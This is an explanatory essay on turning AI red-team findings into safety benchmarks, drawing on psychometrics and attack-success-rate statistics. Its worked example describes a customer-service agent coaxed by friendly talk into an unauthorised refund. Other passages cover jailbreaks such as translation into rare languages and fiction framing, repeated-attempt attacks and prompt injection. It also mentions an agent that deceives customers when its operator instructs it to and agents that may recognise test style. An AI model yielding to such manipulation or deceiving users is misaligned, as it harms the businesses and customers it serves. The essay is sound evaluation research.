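# From red-team findings to AI safety benchmarks: what the conversion keeps and what it loses

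## From a red-team finding to a benchmark item

In AI, red teaming is open-ended testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. They may try to get a chatbot to explain how to commit a crime, reveal someone's private data, or break the rules of the company that runs it. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for groups that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Computer security later adopted the term for people who study a system as an attacker would.

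A red-team finding is one failure, with the circumstances in which it occurred. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, or items, each with a rule for scoring the response, and it gives models comparable scores. The judge that applies the rule may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. Safety benchmarks often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of items, on which the judge decides that the model failed. Reports should always state which unit they use because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), published rates usually count the goals an attacker reached rather than the attacks that worked, despite the name. The construct is the attribute that the makers of a test want its score to measure. It can be as specific as a tendency to refuse harmful requests or as broad and vague as "safety".

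Developers often turn red-team findings into benchmark items. Whether the score still reflects what the benchmark is meant to measure depends on what the red team found and how developers convert each finding.

### What red teams produce

A US executive order of 2023 defined AI red teaming as organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. It didn't specify which flaws count, who should look for them or what to do with the results. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They found no agreed definition of red teaming, and its purpose was often vague. The testers were hand-picked experts in some cases, and in others crowdworkers, visitors to a public event or language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies tested for six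 or seven months before release. The short sessions led some testers to keep returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Only three of the six exercises led to any published examples of the failures.

A follow-up by Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, covers 228 exercises and methods and sorts their instructions along thirteen dimensions, such as length, the expertise testers need and the time they get. The instructions for one exercise were to "make the AI behave badly". Others named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Some never defined a harmful response. Two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may therefore have almost nothing in common, and Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than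 a discovery". The people who write the instructions therefore have much influence over which findings are available to turn into benchmark items.

### Why developers want the conversion

Red teaming is expensive, and a company cannot easily repeat it for every new version of a model. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give this as a reason to turn the results, wherever possible, into evaluations that can be rerun faster and less expensively. In their example, open-ended testing of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, exposed gaps in areas such as misinformation and images of self-harm. OpenAI then had its language model GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' own. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused or sufficiently rewrote each offending request before DALL-E 3 generated an image.

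Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes the same process in general terms. Experts first probe a model ad hoc, then standardise their inputs as they learn what works. A language model then writes "hundreds or thousands of variations" to cover more ground. The company wanted red teaming to produce something that gains value over time, and it had already used the method for national-security risks and election integrity.

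Microsoft's red team seems to take the opposite view. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) includes "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among its eight lessons. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure existing notions of harm, whereas a red team can examine an unfamiliar capability and work out what harm would mean there. Harm also depends on the setting, since a model that helps with fiction in one product may summarise patient records in another. The two positions overlap in part. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that findings can inform new benchmarks, and Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers most where no reliable benchmark exists yet. Neither company claims that a benchmark built from red-team findings can replace the red team.

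### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses a language model as a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. Over 26 friendly messages, a tester chats with the agent about a birthday, thanks it often and asks for small favours it is allowed to grant. Then she asks for a refund on a $60 kettle she bought three months ago, and the agent issues it. The case and its numbers are invented, but most of the steps that follow come from developers' accounts.

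The tester first records the finding. At OpenAI, a typical record includes the conversation, a category, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level or on other context. It may omit the four approaches that failed before this one (an angry customer, a forged receipt and so on), which would show that the agent resists most kinds of pressure. It may also omit the tester's hunch about why friendliness would work, which is the part a second tester could build on.

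Next the team tries to reproduce the failure, because language models respond with some randomness. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that participants in a public red-teaming event at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2024 had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. If the shop's team replays the conversation 20 times and the agent pays in 6, the finding stands. A failure that occurs once in 500 replays would have had about a 4% chance of showing up in those 20, so the team would probably have dropped it, however bad it was. A replay also differs from the original conversation, because the tester wrote each message in answer to what the agent had just said, and on replay the agent says other things.

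Twenty-six messages are awkward to store, run and check, so someone shortens them to one, in which a cheerful customer asks for a refund on a three-month-old kettle. This is probably the most damaging cut. The earlier turns may well have caused the failure, and an agent that refuses the short request every time could still give way after an hour of pleasant talk. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes a method that keeps the earlier turns by having a second language model play the customer through a whole conversation. But the refund task that illustrates the method has a limit of ten turns, which would end this conversation during the talk about the birthday, before the agent failed.

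The finding then needs a category. After a campaign, the team must decide which examples fall under existing policies and whether they violate them, which Ahmad and colleagues call a key challenge. Where no policy applies, the team must write one or decide what the model should do. The choice of category shapes the test. When testers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, the company could have treated this mainly as a fraud risk or as a departure from the assistant's preset voice. The evaluations it built detect such departures. The kettle case might go under fraud, manipulation or breach of company policy. If the benchmark item keeps only the category, it loses the severity, so a $60 refund counts the same as a $6,000 one. It also loses the setting, such as whether a person at this shop reviews refunds before the money leaves.

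A language model now writes 200 variants of the item, for example by replacing the kettle with shoes and the birthday with a graduation. The set looks far larger, but all the variants are based on the same idea, and the customers are friendly in the way the model portrays friendliness.

Each variant needs a scoring rule. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task, but this is hard with refunds. Experts could disagree, for example, about whether an agent has failed if it promises a refund and never sends it. The transcript can differ from the shop's database, so the rule must specify which one counts. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, has a category for policy violations that covers any action against the agent's instructions. The category also covers irreversible steps, such as refunds, that the agent takes without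 a disclosure the policy requires or without a clear sign that the user wants them.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a case that a rule of that kind would miss. The operator's instructions forbid the agent to tell customers that a refund was denied and require it to say that the request is with Finance, although nobody sent it there. The reply that obeys these instructions is the wrong one. A judge who looks for breaches of instructions would pass it, while a judge who looks for deception would fail it. A rule can also mark good service as failure. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking item by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result. Whatever the shop decides, the tester's broad sense that something had gone wrong has been reduced to a narrow check, such as whether a refund appears in the database.

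The team then filters the set. It removes duplicates and broken items; Anthropic warns that a task which frontier models never pass in many trials is usually faulty. It also removes items that every model handles well. This is selection on failure, because an item stays when some model failed it. OpenAI openly describes doing this in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.5 (2026). It built its "Production Benchmarks" around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses, because its earlier tests were close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score so near the top that a test no longer separates them. Because this filtering removes items that models passed, the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often the models behave well.

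If all 150 remaining items call for a refusal, an agent that refuses every refund gets a perfect score. This gap is easier to close than the previous one. Anthropic advises including cases where the behaviour should occur, which here means requests from customers who are entitled to a refund.

Finally, the team averages the verdicts. The agent pays out on 27 of the 150 items, with one attempt at each, for an attack success rate of 18%. That figure counts a mistaken payout of $5 the same as one of $5,000, and it doesn't show whether the 27 failures have anything in common. It also doesn't update the earlier rate of 6 in 20, because that rate counted runs of one long conversation.

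### Three uses of the finished set

The least demanding use is a regression test, which checks whether a known, repaired failure has come back. Such tests are needed because a product's behaviour may change when a model provider releases a new version or someone edits a prompt template, even if nobody has touched the visible code (Zhou, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, 2026). Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100% on these tests, so that any drop signals a fault. The shop needs to know only that the item triggers the failure in the unrepaired agent and that the judge recognises it, but it can't be certain of this for the shortened kettle item. If the old agent already refused the one-message version, a pass by the new agent is no evidence of a repair.

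Ranking two agents also requires giving both the same number of attempts, using a judge that is equally accurate on both, and choosing items that favour neither. A set built from the failures of the shop's present agent will tend to make a new agent look good, because nobody has searched for the new agent's weak points. Suppose the present agent fails on 18% of items and the new one on 9%. The new agent may follow policy better, or it may refuse more customers of every kind. To tell which, the shop needs to establish construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the intended concept. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that much red-team work doesn't try to measure anything and serves as an "existence proof", an example showing that a bad behaviour can happen.

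Estimating safety in use also requires valid measurement, along with facts that the benchmark does not contain. Suppose that one customer conversation in 2,000 is long, friendly and ends in a request that the policy forbids, and that the agent gives way in 30% of them, as it did in the replays. This failure then occurs in about 15 of every 100,000 conversations. The calculation does not use the benchmark score of 18%, and the shop can get the figure of one in 2,000 only from its own traffic. The shop would also need to know how much harm each failure does, and how often all the failures that its red team never found occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's failure to identify risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources. OpenAI similarly cautions that the error rates in its Production Benchmarks are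 "not representative of average production traffic". For its alignment tests, OpenAI has a separate set of evaluations whose prompts represent how people outside the company use ChatGPT.

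## How psychologists turn observed incidents into a scale

Psychologists also turn things people do or say into a number, usually with a scale, which is a set of items whose combined score measures an attribute nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or hopelessness. The steps for building a scale are fairly settled, though psychologists still disagree about what the score means. A team that turns red-team findings into a benchmark takes many of the same steps in a different order. Psychologists try to decide what they are measuring before they write any items, and they don't rely on the items until a second group of people has answered them.

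### From a definition to a pool of items

Jane Loevinger set out the reasoning in a 1957 monograph. She split construct validity into a substantive component (whether the items cover the attribute), a structural one (whether the items relate to each other as expected for that attribute) and an external one (whether the scores relate to things outside the test as they should). *Constructing Validity* (Clark and Watson, 1995) turned her scheme into practical advice. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides the work into nine steps, from defining the construct to testing validity.

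The definition has to distinguish the construct from related ones. Clark and Watson would have the developer of a hopelessness scale explain how hopelessness differs from depression, anxiety and guilt, because measures of such negative feelings correlate strongly with each other. A short written description is enough to start with, and they don't require a finished theory. In a 2019 update of their article, they also warned against "conglomerate" constructs, which put several loosely related attributes under one name. "Safety" is a plausible example.

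Developers next write a deliberately oversized pool of items. Loevinger wanted the pool to "sample all possible contents which might comprise the putative trait", under every known theory of the trait, not just the developer's own. It should therefore include items that the developer expects to discard. Clark and Watson explain that later analysis can identify weak items but not content that the pool omits. Boateng and colleagues recommend a pool at least twice as long as the final scale, and some researchers prefer five times. *Item Selection as the Cause and Solution to Validity Problems in Psychology* adds an earlier stage, in which developers define the whole universe of possible items from which they will draw the pool.

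Developers draw items from theory, older scales and people's own accounts. Two researchers interviewed 10 household heads and 26 women before settling the questions for a measure of food insecurity in northern Burkina Faso. Red teaming resembles these interviews, but a benchmark built only from red-team findings lacks a theoretical source, such as a list of harms worked out from what the system can do.

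Each item should also test only one thing. Clark and Watson criticise a true-or-false item which states that the respondent never drinks and drives for fear of the police. Someone who avoids drinking and driving because it is dangerous has no good answer. The shortened kettle request from the refund example has a similar fault if the agent can refuse because it fails to find the order.

### Expert review and Lawshe's ratio

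The pool then goes to experts, typically five to seven, who took no part in writing it. In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to turn their opinions into a number. Each expert marks an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts call the item essential, its content validity ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

The ratio is −1 when no expert calls the item essential, 0 when exactly half do and 1 when all do. With ten experts, eight votes give (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6 and nine give 0.8. Lawshe's cut-off for a panel of ten is 0.62, so eight votes just miss it. Lawshe wanted a level of agreement that chance would produce less than about 5% of the time. If ten experts chose between "essential" and "not essential" by tossing coins, eight or more would choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time, and nine or more about 1.1%. For the same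 reason, a panel of five has to be unanimous.

The ratio applies only to items that the experts see, so all 150 items in the refund benchmark could score 1.0 even though none involves a stolen account. Experts must also judge whether the set covers the domain, and Boateng and colleagues treat agreement on that as a condition of content validity. Psychologists often neglect content validation too. According to *Content Validation Guidelines*, researchers who study organisations use it less often than other kinds of validation.

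### Pilot, item analysis and a second sample

Before the main survey, a few people answer the draft items aloud and explain how they arrive at each answer. Boateng and colleagues suggest 5 to 15 interviews over two or three rounds. One team building a scale about people who inject drugs together dropped eight items after seven interviews. A larger and more varied group then answers every item in the pool. Clark and Watson recommend at least 300 respondents, including patients if the scale is for clinical use, because a construct can have different properties in students and patients.

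Scale developers usually drop an item if more than 95% of people answer it the same way, because it does little to distinguish between them. Clark and Watson make an exception for items such as "I have things in my possession that I can't explain how I got". Very few students would agree with it, but some patients with severe dissociation (a disruption of memory and identity) would, so the item helps identify people at the far end of the scale. The safety equivalent is an item that every current model passes but a more dangerous one might fail. A team would discard such an item if it kept only those that current models fail.

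Items that measure a single attribute should also correlate with each other. The usual summary is Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised items is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.2 give 0.71, just above the 0.70 that researchers often accept. Two hundred items with the same weak correlation give 0.98. If the shop gave its 200 variants of the kettle request to a large number of agents, the set would probably look extremely reliable, although it repeats one idea. Loevinger called this trap the attenuation paradox. Developers who push consistency too high end up with near-duplicates, and the scale covers less of its construct.

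Developers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations. These dimensions are at first a hypothesis, because the developers chose them to fit one set of answers. A good test uses answers from different people. For a 26-item scale of confidence in coping, developers worked out the structure on participants in one clinical trial, then checked it on participants in another. Developers can also give the same people the scale twice to see whether their scores are stable.

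In the last stage, psychologists compare scores on the scale with other measures of the same people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

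Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough bounds on how much of the variation in test scores is due to the trait the test is meant to measure. Suppose that a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the share due to creativity, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. Reporting such a wide interval is more honest than stating that the test "is valid", but few tests in any field come with one.

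When the results disappoint, scale developers are supposed to rewrite the items or even rethink the construct. Psychologists often fail to meet this standard, which AI developers would be borrowing. Clark and Watson found little sign in the articles they examined that building a scale had changed anyone's idea of the construct. Of the studies covered by the review *Scale development*, 81% reported limitations in their samples and 20% reported a lack of stronger evidence for validity or reliability. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that psychologists use the term "construct validity" much more often than they do the validation work.

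### Scales that begin with incidents

Two older methods from the study of work come closest to what red teams do. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) describes a method that grew out of research on US Army Air Forces aircrews during the Second World War. Researchers asked people who had seen the work to describe particular occasions when someone did it especially well or badly. Observers had to report what the person did and what followed, not a general opinion of them. The researchers then grouped the incidents into types of behaviour that mattered for success or failure. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* recommends the method for job analysis partly because it captures how employees interpret their own work.

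Flanagan's rule for most purposes was to stop collecting incidents when another 100 added only two or three new critical behaviours. A simple job might need 50 or 100 incidents in total and a complicated one several thousand. A red team could easily count the new kinds of failure in each 100 findings. If the latest 100 include 30 new kinds, it is too early to settle on the benchmark's items.

The reverse inference is weaker, because a count that levels off shows only that these testers, with these methods, have stopped finding new kinds of failure. Testers who keep returning to one easily produced harm, as some crowdworkers did in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, will reach that point early. Flanagan's observers reported good performance as well as bad, whereas red teams mostly record failures. If the shop kept the conversations in which its agent resisted pressure, it could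 compare them with the kettle case and perhaps see what made the difference.

Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall added a check on categories in 1963, when they built rating scales for nurses. One group of head nurses named the qualities that mattered, such as conscientiousness, and wrote examples of behaviour for each. New judges then sorted the unlabelled examples back into the qualities. Smith and Kendall dropped examples that the judges could not place consistently, along with qualities whose examples the judges kept assigning to other qualities. They called the procedure "retranslation", after the practice of checking a translation by having someone else translate it back.

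Researchers still use similar checks. In the study protocol *Advancing implementation science through measure development and evaluation*, the researchers planned to write ten items for each construct and assumed that half would fail testing. They predicted that experts would assign at least 60% of the items to the intended constructs.

The shop could try this with its refund findings. Suppose ten people who have not seen the original labels sort the birthday conversation, and four choose fraud, three manipulation and three breach of policy. A reader would learn very little from the label, and a separate score for "manipulation" would depend heavily on who did the sorting. But dropping the conversation, as Smith and Kendall's rule requires, could be a mistake. Judges may disagree because a finding is badly described, or because it is a new kind of failure that the categories do not cover.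 Dropping an incident is a small loss in a rating scale for nurses, but a safety team should probably keep disputed findings out of the category scores and send them back to the red team.

### Items that earned their place by separating groups

The best-known alternative selects items by how people answer them and largely ignores what the items appear to mean. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of several hundred true-or-false statements, appeared in the 1940s. Its developers kept statements that patients with a given diagnosis answered differently from people without one. Paul Meehl defended the approach in 1945, arguing that an answer is itself a behaviour and that researchers can discover what it correlates with, whatever the statement seems to be about.

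Keys made this way tend to do worse on new samples, partly because of chance. Suppose 50 patients and 50 other people answer 500 statements that have nothing to do with the illness, and each person has a 50% chance of agreeing with any statement. A developer keeps every statement on which the two groups differ by at least 20 percentage points. About 5.7% of the statements, or some 28, will pass by luck. If the developer gives a point for whichever answer the patients chose more often, the patients will average at least five and a half points more than the others. In new groups, the expected difference is zero. Real keys also contain good items, so the difference between groups shrinks in new samples but doesn't disappear.

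The groups may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Many of the MMPI's "normal" respondents were visitors to the hospital where the patients were staying. An item could separate the two groups because of age, schooling or the experience of being in hospital, and these differences might not appear elsewhere. Clark and Watson report that developers had serious trouble applying such tests to new settings and populations, though 17% of the scale-building articles they examined still relied mainly on this method.

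The MMPI was still useful. Its psychopathic deviate scale was based on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Cronbach and Meehl list later studies that found raised scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. The scale evidently measured something, but it took years of further research to work out what, and no short description fits both the hunters and the actors.

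Selecting items because a model failed them is a cruder version of the same method, since it lacks the comparison group that the MMPI's developers had. A team that keeps the items its current model failed once can't yet tell a lasting weakness from a chance failure. Running the items again on the same model would remove some of the chance failures. Testing other models on the remaining items would show how many of them only the first model fails.

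### What would make the score valid

Psychologists disagree about what all this evidence is meant to establish. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* describes validity as a "catch-all term". The disagreement matters for safety scores because the main accounts of validity could lead to different conclusions about the same benchmark.

The older view tied a test to a criterion, an outcome people already cared about, such as success in a job. Cronbach and Meehl objected that many attributes have no adequate criterion. A construct gets its meaning from what they called a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. Researchers test the network's predictions, and successful predictions support reading the score as a measure of the construct. Someone who rejects the network therefore has no reason to accept the validation. If one psychologist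 takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may support the test for the second and count against it for the first. Two companies that report "safety" scores may well have the same problem if one counts only harmful answers and the other also counts needless refusals.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later treated validity as a single judgement about whether evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. A score can mislead because the test leaves out important parts of the construct, or because something irrelevant affects the results. Messick also included the consequences of using the test in this judgement, so the shop would have to ask whether rewarding low failure rates leads its developers to build an agent that refuses legitimate refunds.

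Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a much narrower definition in 2004. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. Correlations can be evidence of validity, but they aren't validity itself, and the consequences of using a test are a separate matter. Suppose an agent refuses the benchmark's requests because it recognises the style of a test. Its score might still happen to match its record with real customers, but a disposition to follow the refund policy would not have produced it. Critics can reply that scientists often improve a measuring instrument long before they know whether what it measures exists.

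Borsboom treats validity as a property of the test. *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?* takes the more common position that only conclusions drawn from scores can be more or less valid, and that validation never ends. The second position is easier to apply to benchmarks, because people use the same set of items to check a repair, rank models and estimate safety in use. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, puts it as two questions from her training in biology: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support?

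### Stage by stage against AI practice

AI developers have started to ask for some of the same steps. The first recommendation in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, is to define the phenomenon, and the last is to justify construct validity. In 2026 Anthropic announced $5 million in grants for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, and *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives the company's guidance on rigorous tests. The table compares this guidance with the routine from psychology and the conversion used in the refund example.

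| Stage | Psychological scale | Red-team findings made into items | Anthropic's wellbeing guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | Written definition, with boundaries, before any item | A risk category, often chosen after the finding | Precise construct, criteria for pass and fail, and supporting evidence |
| Build the pool | Theory and interviews; at least twice the final length | Failures that testers reached, plus variants by a language model | Harmful answers and needless refusals, at several levels of severity |
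| Expert review | Five to seven judges who did not write the items | Staff decide which policy applies | Clinical and subject experts help with design and borderline cases |
| Pilot | People explain their answers aloud | Replays, then removal of broken items | Researchers read a sample of transcripts |
| Item analysis | Drop items that separate nobody or fit poorly with the rest | Drop items that every model passes | Avoid ambiguous items and sets on which leading models barely differ |
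| Fresh sample | New people test the structure | New models take the same items | No equivalent step |
| Reliability | Agreement among items; repeat testing | Sometimes one attempt per item | Several attempts, averaged; AI graders checked against human experts |
| Outside evidence | Other measures and later outcomes | Traffic data, if the company has them | Comparison with real use where possible |
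| Revision | Rewrite items or redefine the construct | Add harder items when scores reach the top | No equivalent step |

Anthropic is stricter than most scale developers about how answers are judged. A "true" ticked on a questionnaire needs little interpretation, but someone or something has to decide whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. Anthropic wants researchers to compare an AI grader's verdicts with those of human experts, report the agreement and consider using a grader other than the models under test. It lists "circular AI-as-judge", in which a model grades itself or a related model, among the common faults. It also gives rough minimum sizes of 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. A hundred versions of one scenario that differ only in the customer would presumably not count as 100 distinct items, though the guidance has no rule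 for deciding.

Long conversations matter here because a one-message item cannot contain problems that depend on several messages. In its grant announcement, Anthropic points out that a user in distress may not mention self-harm at first, and that ordinary advice about weight loss could harm someone who described an eating disorder earlier in the chat.

The largest remaining gap is that Anthropic's guidance has no step for checking whether models' answers follow the dimensions used to score them. Anthropic suggests dividing a construct into dimensions that graders mark separately as pass or fail. This makes the grading clearer, but the researcher chooses the dimensions in advance. Psychologists would treat those dimensions as a hypothesis and test it on new respondents.

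### A safety test as an inspection checklist

A developer could object that much of this is irrelevant, because a safety benchmark might simply be a list of things that a system must not do, each important on its own. A car inspector likewise checks the brakes, the headlights and the tyres. Good brakes don't cause good headlights, and nobody asks whether the three share an underlying trait of roadworthiness.

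Psychometricians describe this difference as one between reflective measures and formative indexes. In a reflective measure, the attribute causes the answers, as anxiety causes both worry and poor sleep. In a formative index, the items together define what the score means. For example, divorce and job loss both add to a count of stressful events, although either can happen without the other. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for tests that don't assume a hidden trait, since in a sample of someone's work the behaviour "may be an end in itself".

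If a benchmark is formative, its items don't need to correlate, a low alpha isn't a flaw, and researchers can't use factor analysis to decide which items to keep. The usual reason for removing easy items also no longer applies, since saturation is then a problem only for people who want to rank models. A car inspector still tests the brakes when 99% of cars pass, and a benchmark used as a safety check should likewise keep an important item that every current model handles correctly.

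Other requirements become stricter for a formative index, which needs an explicit list of what belongs in it and a reason for every omission. Dropping one of several similar questions from an anxiety scale loses a little precision, but dropping the brake check from a vehicle inspection changes what a pass means. Lawshe's question, whether an item is essential, is well suited to deciding what belongs. The judge must still be accurate, repeated tests should agree, and someone has to show that systems that pass cause less harm in use.

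The weights also need to be justified. Suppose one agent fails 6 of 150 items, each time by refunding $5 too much, while another fails 2 but sends a customer's bank details to a stranger both times. The second has the lower attack success rate, 1.3% against 4%, but most shops would rather use the first. A minimum standard for each type of serious failure would suit a checklist better than an average.

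How far the objection applies depends on what developers claim. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), also from Anthropic, reduces a safety evaluation to whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input", which sounds like an inspection. But it also defines such an evaluation as a measure of the model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and a propensity extends to inputs that nobody has tried. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that three factors explain most of the variation between models across eight benchmarks, which is some evidence that safety behaviours are correlated.

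The comparison with a car also fails for individual items. An inspector tests the same brakes that the driver will use, but the kettle request is only one example of a much larger class, in which customers use friendliness to get refunds they are not entitled to, and the shop cares about the class. Each line of the checklist therefore needs several different items that measure something in common, even if the lines themselves are unrelated. The exception is a regression test for one exact input, where the item itself is what the shop wants to check.

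This matters most once developers train on the items. Such training may make an agent safer, or it may only raise its score. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar distinction for coaching in schools, where a test remains a good measure if coaching improves pupils' intellectual functioning as well as their scores, but is a poor one if coaching improves only their test-taking. To find out which has happened, the shop can ask someone who has not seen the benchmark to write new friendly conversations, and compare the agent's failure rate on them before and after the repair.

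## What statistics lets a set of found failures show

Suppose the shop writes new conversations, and its repaired agent gives way in 9% of them instead of 18%. Fairly simple statistics can show how strongly that result suggests the repair worked, provided the shop recorded how it chose the conversations and how many times it ran each one.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like a survival rate in a clinical trial. The quantity it estimates, the estimand, might be the chance that a harmful request from some defined population gets a harmful answer on the first try. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison between two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are comparable. Two-year survival on a new drug, for example, is not comparable to three-year survival on the old one.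 The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its estimand accurately.

Differences in the number of attempts often break the first condition. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1%, this gives 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which the inventors of one attack on Meta's Llama 2 model reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for a rival attack. The inventors had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for their own attack, but had taken a single response for the rival.

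Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 undisguised harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's refusals) had reported 88% for the best one on the same model, also with about 50 attempts but with a different judge. Much of the apparent power of these techniques may therefore come from repetition.

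The number of attempts each attack gets can reverse their ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that hides it in a science-fiction story. On the open model Vicuna-7B, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses and the story had one. When each attack got five responses, and rewriting ran one search instead of five, rewriting trailed by 50 points.

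The formula also assumes that all attempts are equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. One strong attempt got past the model's defences 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th in one setting without safeguards. The formula predicts almost exactly 100% by the 200th. The rates probably fall short because some targets fail within the first few attempts while others resist nearly all of them.

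Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation by giving each harmful request its own chance of success. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A team that compares attacks should therefore report how the success rate changes with the number of attempts, not just a single rate.

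*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, so the rate falls as attempts increase. This method is useful for judging whether a finding is stable. Counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeds is better suited to judging danger, because an attacker usually needs only one success.

The second condition, measurement validity, depends heavily on the judge. Suppose the judge catches a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses. If the true failure rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

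tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both actually fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates average 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of failures and flags 16% of harmless responses on the first system, but catches 90% and flags 30% on the second. Repeated attempts make false alarms more common. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will mark 63% of safe items as failures over 100 independent attempts.

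Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate. One of their attacks translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a rule that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model applied more detailed criteria. They read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

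### Keeping the items that a model failed

Even with equal attempts and a perfect judge, a comparison can be unfair because of how the team chose its items. Suppose models A and B each fail 5% of 10,000 prompts, and their failures are independent. Each model fails 500 prompts, and 25 of these are the same. A team that keeps the 500 prompts A failed will report a failure rate of 100% for A and 5% for B. If the team had attacked B first and kept its failures instead, the scores would be reversed, even though both models fail equally often on the full set of prompts.

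Real models probably share many weaknesses, which narrows the gap. If each model fails a share p of all prompts and the correlation between their failures is r, then B fails p + r(1 − p) of the prompts that A failed. With p = 5% and r = 0.3, B fails 33.5% of those prompts, while A still fails 100%.

The team could instead keep every prompt that either model failed. If failures are independent, that makes 975 prompts, and A and B each fail 51% of them, so the comparison between the two is fair again. But a third model, just as weak and with its own independent failures, would fail only 5%. A benchmark built from existing models' failures therefore tends to make a new model look safer than it is.

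OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this. One of its jailbreak tests uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI describes those models' lower refusal rates on it as expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This helps show whether the training works against an unfamiliar attacker, but the selection remains because that attacker also targeted the older models.

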